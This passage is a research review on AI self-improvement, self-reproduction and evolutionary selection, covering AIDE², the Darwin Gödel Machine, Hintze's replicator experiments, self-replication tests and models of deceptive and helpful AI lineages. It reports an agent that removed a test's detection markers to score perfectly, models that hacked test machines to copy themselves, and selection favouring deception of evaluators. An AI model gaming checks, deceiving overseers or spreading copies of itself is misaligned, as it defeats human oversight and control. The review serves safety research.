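*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built to improve an agent that does AI research. The system changes only the agent's harness, the code around a language model that controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. In an inner loop, the agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. In an outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first and keeps the new version only if it scores better on data that the new version cannot see. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score better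 just by using more computing power.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks that the loop had not used to select rewrites, including one on weather forecasting.

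If one change in 14 were accepted, the model that takes three days to copy itself would find an improvement in about six weeks instead of 8,000 years. This estimate is rough because AIDE² improved the code around a language model, not the model itself. Changes to a model's weights might succeed less often and take much longer to test.

AIDE² left useless code behind, as random mutation does. The final agent had a rule to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed its test runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution it chose. They say the evolved agents are hard to interpret and that it is unclear which parts improve performance.

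Despite the paper's title, the same agent, built by human engineers, wrote all the rewrites in the main run. To test whether an improved agent would be better at making further improvements, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. An agent from halfway through the main run wrote the rewrites in three new runs, and the engineers' agent wrote them in three others. After 50 steps, the average score was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent may have reached that level sooner, but three runs each were too few to tell.

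This is the best evidence here on whether self-improvement compounds, and it does not show that it does. The main run last improved at step 85, so progress had not stopped. But the main run and both sets of new runs ended at almost the same score, which may mean that further changes to the harness could add little, or that much higher scores were hard to reach on these tasks.

### Other successors and their limits

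Several newer systems try to make the search less wasteful. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which evaluates a possible parent by how well all its descendants perform, not just by its own score. *RSI-Anything* (2026) adds a model that predicts the effects of a change and uses the predictions to choose candidates, which could save a lot of testing if the predictions are good. Another system, Hyperagents, can also change the procedure it uses to make modifications.

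In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to make each other crash. There was no fixed set of tasks. Each round evolved a new program to beat all the earlier ones, so the challenge kept growing. The instructions in Core War's language include numbers, which Ray left out of Tierra's to make random mutation workable. The language model handled them, and its programs became generally more robust. However, separate runs converged on similar behaviour, so an arms race with no fixed goal can still produce a narrow range of results.

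A more basic limit is the language model each system uses. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs frozen, and say the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot get far beyond what the underlying model can do. When they gave their best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. The improvements evolved with one model therefore also worked with another on SWE-bench, but the equivalent gains on Polyglot were only about one percentage point.

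So far, much of the progress in such systems has come from better language models, which people train. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents rewrite the code that trains their own models. This would remove the reliance on people to improve the models, but each generation would take far more time and computing power.

### Whether human-set tests make this breeding

Müller and colleagues think techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are bringing AI closer to an ecosystem scenario, because the machine's open-ended search also improves its ability to write code. Boudry objects that people chose the machine's tests, whereas programs in Tierra spread without having to satisfy anyone. Boudry also quotes an AI model's comparison of the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder.

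Boudry is right that people were in control. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for choosing parents and for admitting agents to the archive, and the agents could not change them. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit and kept a record of each change. By the definition used here, the selection was human-controlled, even though people did not write the changes.

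But whoever controls the tests does not necessarily control what evolves. Zhang and colleagues also tried to evolve agents that would not falsely claim to have used their tools. As Lo and Zhao recount, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. It passed the test without fixing the problem, as in their model of the wrong target.

Traits that nobody selects for can also improve. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on writing fast code for graphics chips. An agent could score well with code that ran fast in isolation but brought little benefit in a real program. The first agent did this in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Although selection did not reward this change, it used hidden data, which probably favoured solutions that worked outside the test.

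The final agent in AIDE² also repaired a scoring program that crashed on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this change but less so about control, because an agent that can alter how its work is scored has some influence over whether it is selected.

Future systems may give people less control over selection. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents change how the archive works and letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. People would then set only the starting conditions, which would weaken Boudry's argument. But people could still switch the system off, which separates even this case from an AI system that has gone feral.

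### AI research inside AI companies

These experiments improve small agents in isolation, but AI companies also use AI to develop the models that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

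Srikanth and colleagues cite agents that can already generate research ideas, run the experiments and write the papers. They also cite reports of common failures, such as drifting from the plan or declaring success too early. Judges sometimes rate a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrinks once somebody carries the ideas out.

If agents take over more of this work at AI companies, they will supply more of the directed variation in AI development. People would still control selection as long as they decided which models to train and release.

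Long projects are harder to automate than single tasks. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of finishing the project without help is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If its success rate on each task rose to 90%, that chance would be about 59%. A person who checks the work and steps in after each failure therefore helps a great deal when the success rate is 50%, and much less when it is 90%.

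## Whether language models can reproduce with inherited variation

In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes the changes but does not itself evolve. These systems are not enough for the displacement argument, which depends on AI systems that reproduce and pass on their own differences.

The easiest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy its weight file. A million identical copies could do a lot of damage, but they would not be evolving, because they have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Some may spread further than others because they run on better machines, but their own copies don't inherit that advantage.

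Hintze compares file copying, which other researchers had already demonstrated, with four methods that allow inherited differences:

| Method | What the child inherits | Where differences come from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Writing out a genome | The genome | Mistakes in writing it out | Training a tiny model |
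| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing out the genome | Days of computing |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Hintze discusses it but did not test it.

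### Selection for better copying

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, to be used first as instructions for building its offspring and then as something to copy into them. The genome in Hintze's experiments is used in both ways. A sandbox that Hintze calls the box runs the genome as a program to train the child, then collects the genome that the child writes out. The box treats every model alike and never edits a genome, so all the mutations come from the models' mistakes.

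In the simplest version, every mutation was lethal. One, for example, changed the name the program used to save its child, so the box never found the child. The version with its settings on 48 separate lines could tolerate more mistakes, but it copied very poorly at first.

Each model in this second experiment had a budget of 40 trillion calculations. Training the model used up part of the budget, and each offspring cost another trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for its training, so it could afford 24 offspring. Since only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, it left

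24 × 0.055 ≈ 1.3 exact copies,

which is barely enough to keep a lineage going. Over the next three generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

Two mutations rescued the population. The first made the network slightly larger, which increased the computation needed for training. Its carrier therefore had only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second raised the learning rate, and 21 of its carrier's 25 offspring were exact copies. By generation 16, when copy fidelity had reached 92%, all 88 working models descended from carriers of both mutations.

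Each mutation had deleted a line break, which ran two settings together and disabled them. Hintze had deliberately given the ancestor bad settings, so these random deletions easily improved the program by disabling a few of them. The experiment is good evidence that selection can act on language models that reproduce, but much weaker evidence about how often a random change would improve a model that already works well.

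### A perfect controller in 107 steps

Hintze also gave a lineage a task other than copying, since better copying alone is of limited interest. A simulated agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It had a blind spot, so it could not always tell them apart at a glance and had to remember what it had seen. The genome included the agent's controller, a string of 64 letters from a 12-letter alphabet, which allows 12⁶⁴ (about 10⁶⁹) different controllers. A random controller handled about 47% of the blocks correctly, and the best one without memory could handle 77.5% correctly.

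At each step, the current model produced 20 offspring. The box scored their controllers and continued with the offspring that had the best controller among those able to reproduce. Within 8 steps, the lineage had produced a controller that beat every controller without memory. It produced a perfect controller at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor and only about 2,140 controllers tried (107 × 20).

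The lineage succeeded partly because most of its mutations fell in the controller, where they could not break the copying code. Its training code included what Hintze calls a self-mutator, which made each child's predictions slightly uncertain for the controller's 64 letters but for little else. On average, about four of those letters changed in each copy, and 16 of the 20 offspring were otherwise identical to their parent. The changes were still random, since nothing predicted which letters would help. Some disease-causing bacteria also concentrate mutations in a few genes.

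This result is probably the paper's best answer to the claim that random mutation must wreck a program before it can improve it, but it is modest. Hintze chose the task and the scoring rule, so the selection was human-controlled by the definition used here. A simple program that mutated the same table of letters without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model was only a more complicated way to copy the table.

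### Traits that selection ignores

Two other lineages carried material that had no effect on their success. One carried a shortened story by Ambrose Bierce, which lost its title and about 40% of its length in 300 steps. The other carried 100 facts as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

Even the block-catching lineage lost traits that nobody was selecting for. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and the self-mutator later damaged itself and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters. If real AI systems reproduced in this way, any restraint their developers had trained into them would presumably decay too, unless it helped them reproduce. That would limit how long an escaped system kept the docility it inherited from its domesticated ancestors.

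When selection favored copying with less computation, the computation needed per copy in the lineage with the story fell more than 20,000-fold. This was partly because the lineage lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another, which it did not need to output a fixed string. Like the shrinking programs in Tierra, it became better at reproducing by becoming simpler, which is the opposite of what the displacement argument requires.

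### Mutating the weights directly

Training a new model for every child takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried using the weights as the genome. The model still wrote a program, but this program copied the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching task. An error in writing the program could make a child nonviable or alter how it was built, but later generations inherited only changes to the weights.

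The ancestor had 10,761 weights and handled half the blocks correctly. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, one weight in 10,000, each child had about one changed weight on average. Most of those populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them, which biologists call mutational meltdown. At every rate, the surviving models improved a little and then stalled at average scores between 57% and 60%.

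The other lineage had solved this task in 107 steps, but this method failed because its mutations were not confined to the controller. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so most mutations that changed the program at all changed that code, usually for the worse.

Twelve populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters turned part of the instruction for mutating weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. From then on, these populations made perfect copies and could not adapt.

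This is an extreme case of selection lowering the mutation rate, and it can happen quickly. Suppose mutations break one child in ten. A variant that never mutates then leaves 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as many working children as its rivals. In a population of 100, it could grow from a single individual to half the population in

ln(99) / ln(1.11) ≈ 44 generations.

Hintze tried to prevent this by giving any child identical to its parent a fitness of zero, but then all 80 populations died out.

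So evolution in self-copying models may limit itself, which is somewhat reassuring, but the task in these experiments never changed. If people were hunting down the copies, a lineage that could not change might be easy to recognise and delete, and one that still mutated occasionally might outlast it. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a replicator that protects its copying code while letting the rest vary.

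### Teaching a real language model

All of those models were tiny and had learned almost nothing beyond their own genomes. To see whether a real language model could reproduce, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. No genome could contain that much text, so a child has to learn from text its parent generates.

Hintze fine-tuned a parent model to write out a genome, and the parent then generated a large amount of text. A child network, starting from random weights, learned to match the parent's next-token predictions on this text and was also trained to write out the genome. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child wrote worked, and many were exact copies.

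The child was much worse at learning what its parent knew. Hintze measured this with seven benchmarks and calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

For example, if a parent scored 61% on a four-choice test and its child scored 37%, recovery would be (37 − 25) / (61 − 25), or one third. The real child recovered about that much on average after 2 billion tokens.

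Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. If every child recovered a third of its parent's margin over chance, the great-grandchildren would have only (1/3)³, or about 4%, of the original model's margin. Rare knowledge would probably be lost first, because the child kept more of the facts that its parent was most sure of and agreed with its parent most on the kind of text that the parent tended to write.

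More training would help, though it is unclear how much. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. On the benchmarks, however, the best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% recovery, even with 100 billion tokens. A straight line fits those results equally well, so this limit may not be real.

Training time and expense are a bigger obstacle for now. The child trained on 2 billion tokens took about three days on a consumer graphics card, or two days on a rented processor for $100 to $200. With 10 billion tokens, a single child would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. An AI company could go faster, but it would have little reason to reproduce a model this way when it could copy the file.

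Another problem is that the models able to write a self-replicating genome are currently too large to reproduce by teaching. Hintze asked other language models to write one. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models, but none of 18 mostly smaller models did. The smallest successful model had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that Hintze barely had the resources to copy by teaching.

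Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on this path, and is more concerned about tiny replicators, which need so little computing power that they can be evolved today. Someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks. That would be a reason to worry about better malware, but a program that small is unlikely to displace humans.

### Copying and fine-tuning

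A capable model could avoid most of these problems by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning the copy on a collection of texts that it passes on with changes. The child would start with everything its parent had learned, and making it would require one fine-tuning run instead of a complete training run. A bad change to one of the texts would be much less likely to stop the child from working than a bad change to the copying code.

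Researchers have built parts of such a system. Some language models write their own fine-tuning data, and some experiments merge and mutate the weights of populations of models. Hintze knows of no system in which training texts are inherited, mutated and selected, so nobody yet knows whether this method would work. A lineage could still stop changing if its models stopped fine-tuning their copies, or lose rare knowledge if they trained mostly on the lineage's own output.

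Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the child would inherit what its parent had acquired. But the population would still meet Lewontin's conditions if some fine-tuned copies reproduced more than others and their offspring inherited that advantage.

As Farmer and Belin expected, inheriting acquired traits could also make evolution much faster. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". Hintze's failures with random changes to weights are not evidence against this faster route.

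### Self-copying in tests

While Hintze studied reproduction with variation, other researchers tested whether large models could copy themselves. At the end of 2024, a team at Fudan University told two open-weight models to replicate and gave them the software tools they needed. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. BGR stresses that the models were following instructions.

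In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard, counting self-replication only if it could also persist and work in different computing environments. They tested a range of models and found "significant obstacles", such as losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several agents worked together.

By May 2026, models could also copy themselves onto new machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, reports that three open-weight models broke into vulnerable computers on a test network and installed working copies of themselves. Those copies then did the same on other computers.

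In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said many such test environments were "like soft jelly". The researchers had added the vulnerabilities on purpose, and a real company would probably notice something as large as a language model crossing its network. O'Reilly knew of no model that had copied itself to another machine outside a test.

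Smaller models would be harder to notice, and they are improving. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps needed to spread across cheap household devices. These models still made mistakes when combining the steps. Some stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match them by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

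Outside experts mostly agreed that models are heading toward self-replication, but differed on the details. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, said he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models. But he pointed out that the test network was simulated and easy to break into, and thought that calling the result self-replication was "somewhat of a misnomer". In less than two years, models have gone from copying themselves with direct access to a machine to spreading across test networks.

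### From copies to a lasting population

A chain of successful copies in a test is only weak evidence that a population could survive by itself, because the tests mainly measure whether a model can make a copy. For a population to last, each copy has to leave at least one working successor, on average, before somebody deletes it or its computer fails. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to take days to double in number. If doubling took three days, a single copy could have about a thousand descendants after a month with no opposition. But if defenders removed more than half of the copies every three days, the population would shrink.

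Even a lasting population of exact copies would not evolve if the copies inherited only the weights. However, an AI agent can also pass on instructions, code and notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which copies of a small model read notes left by earlier copies. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

This is an exception to the rule that exact copying prevents evolution, because later copies inherited changes in the notes even though the weights stayed the same. It does not show selection, since learning alone could produce the same improvement. But if copies with better notes also spread further, all three of Lewontin's conditions would be met without any change to the weights.

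Notes also avoid some of the problems that Hintze found. Copying them takes almost no resources, a bad one need not be fatal, and a language model can write them for a particular purpose. They can't improve a model beyond what its weights allow, so this kind of evolution might soon level off. It could still help a population adapt to new devices or defences.

### Measuring when a system can evolve

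If an AI system can evolve without changing its weights, safety tests that examine only the model will miss it. Rana and Singh therefore want developers to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks, to determine whether a system can "become a lineage". It would cover the whole system around the model and look for the five properties described earlier: making new instances, keeping inherited information, changing that information, favouring some versions over others, and access to outside resources.

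To show why this is urgent, Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. A developer might test such an agent before release and find nothing wrong, then have a rather different agent a month later. Rana and Singh also point out that deception becomes more serious if deceptive variants can persist, combine with others and spread from one deployment to another.

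The proposed records would cover an agent's prompts, memories and tools, as well as any fine-tuned or merged models. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also have to log risky actions independently and show that they could still shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions.

The five properties distinguish copying from evolving fairly well in the experiments above. The models that spread across Palisade's test network made new instances and had access to other machines, but they copied their weights exactly. Hintze's populations had inheritance, variation and selection, but they had no internet access from inside the box. An agent that combined the properties of both would deserve much more attention than either.

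The proposal's weakness is that its thresholds are mostly yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on renting cloud computers without supervision. An assessment also needs numbers, as Hintze's populations with mutating weights show. These populations could copy themselves, inherit changes and compete, yet most of those with the highest mutation rate died out, and none got far at its task. An auditor would want to know how many working copies each instance leaves on average, what share of changes are harmless, and whether later generations still carry them.

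Researchers would have to get those numbers by observing what a system's descendants do. In the 12 populations that stopped mutating, the mutation rate setting was still intact, so someone who read only the settings would have concluded that the populations were still evolving.

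## Whether selection would favour AI that displaces humans

Even if AI systems could reproduce with inherited variation and keep improving, they would endanger humans only if the traits that spread led them to displace people. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to prevail, but breeders have made dogs obedient through selection. Two mathematical models from 2026 show which traits would prevail under stated conditions. Humans control the computing power throughout in one model, while AI systems can gradually stop needing humans in the other.

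### Fitness under random mutation

Harris starts with biology, where evolution does not always raise fitness. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the change in the average value of any trait. If the trait is fitness itself (w), the equation becomes

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(w Δw) / w̄

Var(w) measures how much fitness varies in the population, and it cannot be negative. Δw is how much fitter a variant's offspring are, on average, than the variant itself. If offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, Δw is zero and average fitness never falls. This is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

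Mutation can cancel the gain from selection. Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves two. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so selection raises the average by 0.25 / 1.5, to about 1.67. But if mutations make one offspring in ten unable to reproduce, the average falls back to 1.67 × 0.9 ≈ 1.5.

Selection can even favour the less fit of two types if its offspring tolerate mutation better. Harris shows this for types whose fitness falls off in a bell curve as mutations move their offspring away from the best design. In the long run, such a type grows each generation by a factor of

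peak fitness × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits that can mutate and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the width of the peak. With two traits, a peak of 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a factor of 0.76. A peak of 1 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation gives 0.90, so the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

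### A tree of designs

AI systems that design their own successors may never return to an earlier design, so Harris models their evolution as an endlessly branching tree. In the model, each program has some probability of proposing each possible successor, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its successors.

What matters in the long run is how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

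g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

where Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, starting from one unit. It is the average factor by which the line grows per generation.

Suppose an AI system proposes two designs, A and B, equally often. People are impressed by A and triple the computing power for its immediate successors, but all of A's descendants have a fitness of only 1. B itself has a fitness of 1, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 2.

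| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| 10 | 3 | 256 | 1% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line eventually takes over, even though A was well ahead in the second generation.

In Harris's example, every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The original program has a fitness of 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and each later change is half the size of the one before. After two generations, the four possible programs have fitnesses of 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and lineage exponents of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Only the line that improves at every step keeps an exponent of 2, and every other line eventually shrinks to a negligible share. The example makes mistakes look more final than they usually are, because no later improvement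 in this tree can make up for a bad step. In Avida, by contrast, a harmful mutation sometimes led to the logic function EQU.

Fitness does not have to rise in the model. If each program proposes only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness can fall to zero.

### Locked copies

Harris proves that average fitness reaches its maximum under two conditions. The fitness of the programs the process can reach must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only locked copies.

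For example, suppose the upper limit on fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Programs that are not locked lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locking, so their numbers can grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. A locked copy with a fitness of 1.95 grows faster and eventually outnumbers them. The same happens for any fitness between 1.8 and 2, so the population's fitness ends up as close to 2 as the designs allow.

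Almost the whole population then consists of programs that no longer design anything new. Some of Hintze's populations reached a similar state by accident when they stopped mutating. Under a weaker condition, in which programs sometimes propose a successor at least as fit as themselves, average fitness can keep rising and falling forever, because that successor's own offspring may be worse.

AI companies keep old models and could run them again, so something like locking is possible. But Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas in a real market an old model becomes less attractive as its rivals improve.

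### Deceiving the evaluators

High fitness in this model means only that people give a program's successors a lot of computing power. To see how that could go wrong, Harris divides fitness into a part from real capability and a part from deceiving evaluators. If the two parts add together, and locking and an upper limit apply, evolution pushes both to their maximum.

For example, suppose a program can gain up to 10 units of computing power by being capable and up to 3 more by being deceptive. Only a program that maximises both gets all 13. An equally capable but honest program gets 10, so the deceptive program's descendants multiply 1.3 times as fast. If the two kinds start out equally common, the deceptive kind is ten times as common after about nine generations.

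The result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception is advantageous. If developers retrain the models they catch being deceptive, only undetected deception is advantageous. Harris also assumes that a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

Harris suggests using automated tests instead of human judgement to allocate computing power. This would remove the reward for fooling people but not for fooling the tests, which one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

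Harris's model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, their reactions to human behaviour, and the mixing of code from different lineages. In the model, humans keep control of the computing power however deceptive the programs become. It therefore supports the worry that human-controlled selection could produce AI that people wrongly trust, but it does not describe how such AI would take control.

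### Helping humans as insurance

In his 1863 letter, Butler also suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a model in which humans and AI affect each other's growth. The paper is a companion to their work on the speed of adaptation.

Each AI instance either uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans or uses them all to make more copies of itself. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "aligned", whatever the reason for it. AI's dependence on humans is not enough to make this behaviour spread, because if helping makes humans more numerous or more capable, every AI lineage benefits, including those that did nothing, while only the helpful lineage gives up resources for copying.

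Shared failures can change this. Instances in one lineage often have the same weights and run on the same infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. Helping humans slightly disadvantages a lineage in normal times, but it saves the lineage after such a fault if humans prefer to restore the instances that helped them.

Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping, and s the chance that humans restore a helpful instance. They restore an unhelpful one by mistake with a chance of 1 − s. Let k be the AI lineage's own capacity for repair, as a fraction of what humans can provide. The share of instances that help in the fastest-growing lineage is

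f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the results are:

| Humans' accuracy (s) | AI self-repair (k) | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | None |
| 100% | 21% | None |

In the first row, a lineage that never helped would die out at the first failure. A lineage that always helped would grow about 5% more slowly per generation than one that helped a fifth of the time. Helping disappears if humans are less than about 85.5% accurate, or if AI systems can do about a fifth of the repair that humans can.

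Lo and Zhao also find a much stronger reason to help. If humans also reward helpful instances in normal times, and the extra reward makes up for what those instances lose by helping, the whole lineage helps. At 95% accuracy, the reward would have to be worth about 11% of what an instance normally produces. Customers and developers already reward systems they find useful, so this reason may be more relevant to today's AI than insurance against rare failures. It still depends on people being able to tell real help from apparent help.

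### How the incentive to help can disappear

AI lineages could invest in repairing themselves. At 95% accuracy, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources on helping humans gains about 9% of humans' repair capacity for its recovery after a failure. If spending the same amount on self-repair adds more, selection switches completely from favouring help for humans to favouring self-repair.

The incentive can also disappear without new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less repair as the AI population grows. An AI lineage whose own repair capacity starts at 2% of what humans provide passes the 20% threshold after growing a little more than tenfold.

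Humans might also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and people who don't check still benefit when AI behaves well. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. But the model treats checking as an inherited trait. Governments could instead fund it through taxes, as they do food inspections, so this is one of the less worrying results.

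Penalties for unhelpful AI can also fail if they are too small or too large. Suppose helping humans reduces a system's reproduction by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Helpful systems then reproduce most only if the penalty cuts reproduction by between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty favours systems that ignore humans. If the penalty is larger, systems that fake helpfulness do best, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never catch the fakes.

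Behaviour that people establish through penalties can also fade quickly once people lose control. Suppose helpful systems leave 5% fewer copies per generation than unhelpful ones. If AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems would fall to about 8% of its original value in that time.

### When some help is too little

Selection might favour some help for humans but not enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

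g + E × [f b − (1 − f) d]

where g is its growth rate without AI, E is how much AI affects humans, f is the share of AI instances that help, b is the benefit from helpful instances and d is the harm from the rest. E rises as AI becomes more abundant. If E can rise without limit, humans eventually decline unless f is greater than d / (b + d).

If help and harm are equally strong, at least half of all AI instances must help humans for the help to offset the harm. In the earlier example, the share that helped never exceeded 20%. Humans would die out in that case if AI could also keep growing faster than the human population without human help. If AI systems could not repair themselves at all, humans would survive, because a shrinking human population would restore fewer AI systems and the harm would fall.

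Chance can decide between these outcomes. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, the share of helpful AI rose within ten human generations above the level that humans needed. Lo and Zhao compare two runs that differed only in their AI failures. Humans flourished in the run with five failures in the first human generation and died out in the run with one, because the extra failures held back the AI population while the human population grew.

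Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. They mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever gives the fastest growth, and that instances in the same lineage choose independently. They also leave out AI systems that understand how humans are selecting them.

The result about extinction depends most on the assumption that AI that doesn't help humans harms them. A program that uses all its resources to copy itself may be useless to people, but it harms them only if it uses something they need or damages their environment.

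### Which resources humans and AI share

Ecologists call one version of this problem competitive exclusion. Two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. If the two strains of bacteria in the earlier example ran short of food, the strain that could survive on thinner broth would eat the food down to a level at which the other starved.

Scientific American's opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that machines, unlike people, don't need oxygen or organic food. It adds that bacteria survived the evolution of animals, and some found new places to live, such as animals' guts. Machines might likewise leave the Earth to us and mine the outer planets.

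Data centres and people both use electricity, land, water and metals. Suppose AI used 2% of the world's electricity, and its use doubled every two years while the total supply stayed the same. It would use the entire supply after about 11 years. In practice, companies would build more power stations and prices would rise, so the outcome would depend on who could pay. Most people pay for what they need by working, and AI competes with them for work much more directly than it competes for food or air.

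Displacement also does not require a shared niche. People have driven many animals to extinction by clearing the forests they lived in, without competing with them for food. An AI population that covered farmland with solar panels could harm humans in the same way.

The article also describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on meeting its people's every need, while the other puts more into resources and technology. Suppose each would grow by 10% a year if it reinvested everything, but the generous country spends a fifth of that potential growth on its people and the other spends a hundredth. They grow by 8% and 9.9%, so the less generous country becomes twice as large as the other in about 40 years and might then take over. This is slow enough for people to notice, and the generous country could defend itself or find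 allies. But the example shows why it would be risky for humans to depend on the generosity of an economy that no longer needs them.

### Computer viruses and parasites

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. A new one may spread quickly at first, but defenders update their software long before it infects every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

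The history of computer viruses is good evidence that self-copying software can be a nuisance for decades without taking over. But the changes ordinary viruses make to their own code mostly disguise them rather than give them new abilities. Human programmers have to write those, so viruses have improved only as fast as people can work. A capable AI system could look for new security flaws itself, try different methods on different computers, and persuade people to help it.

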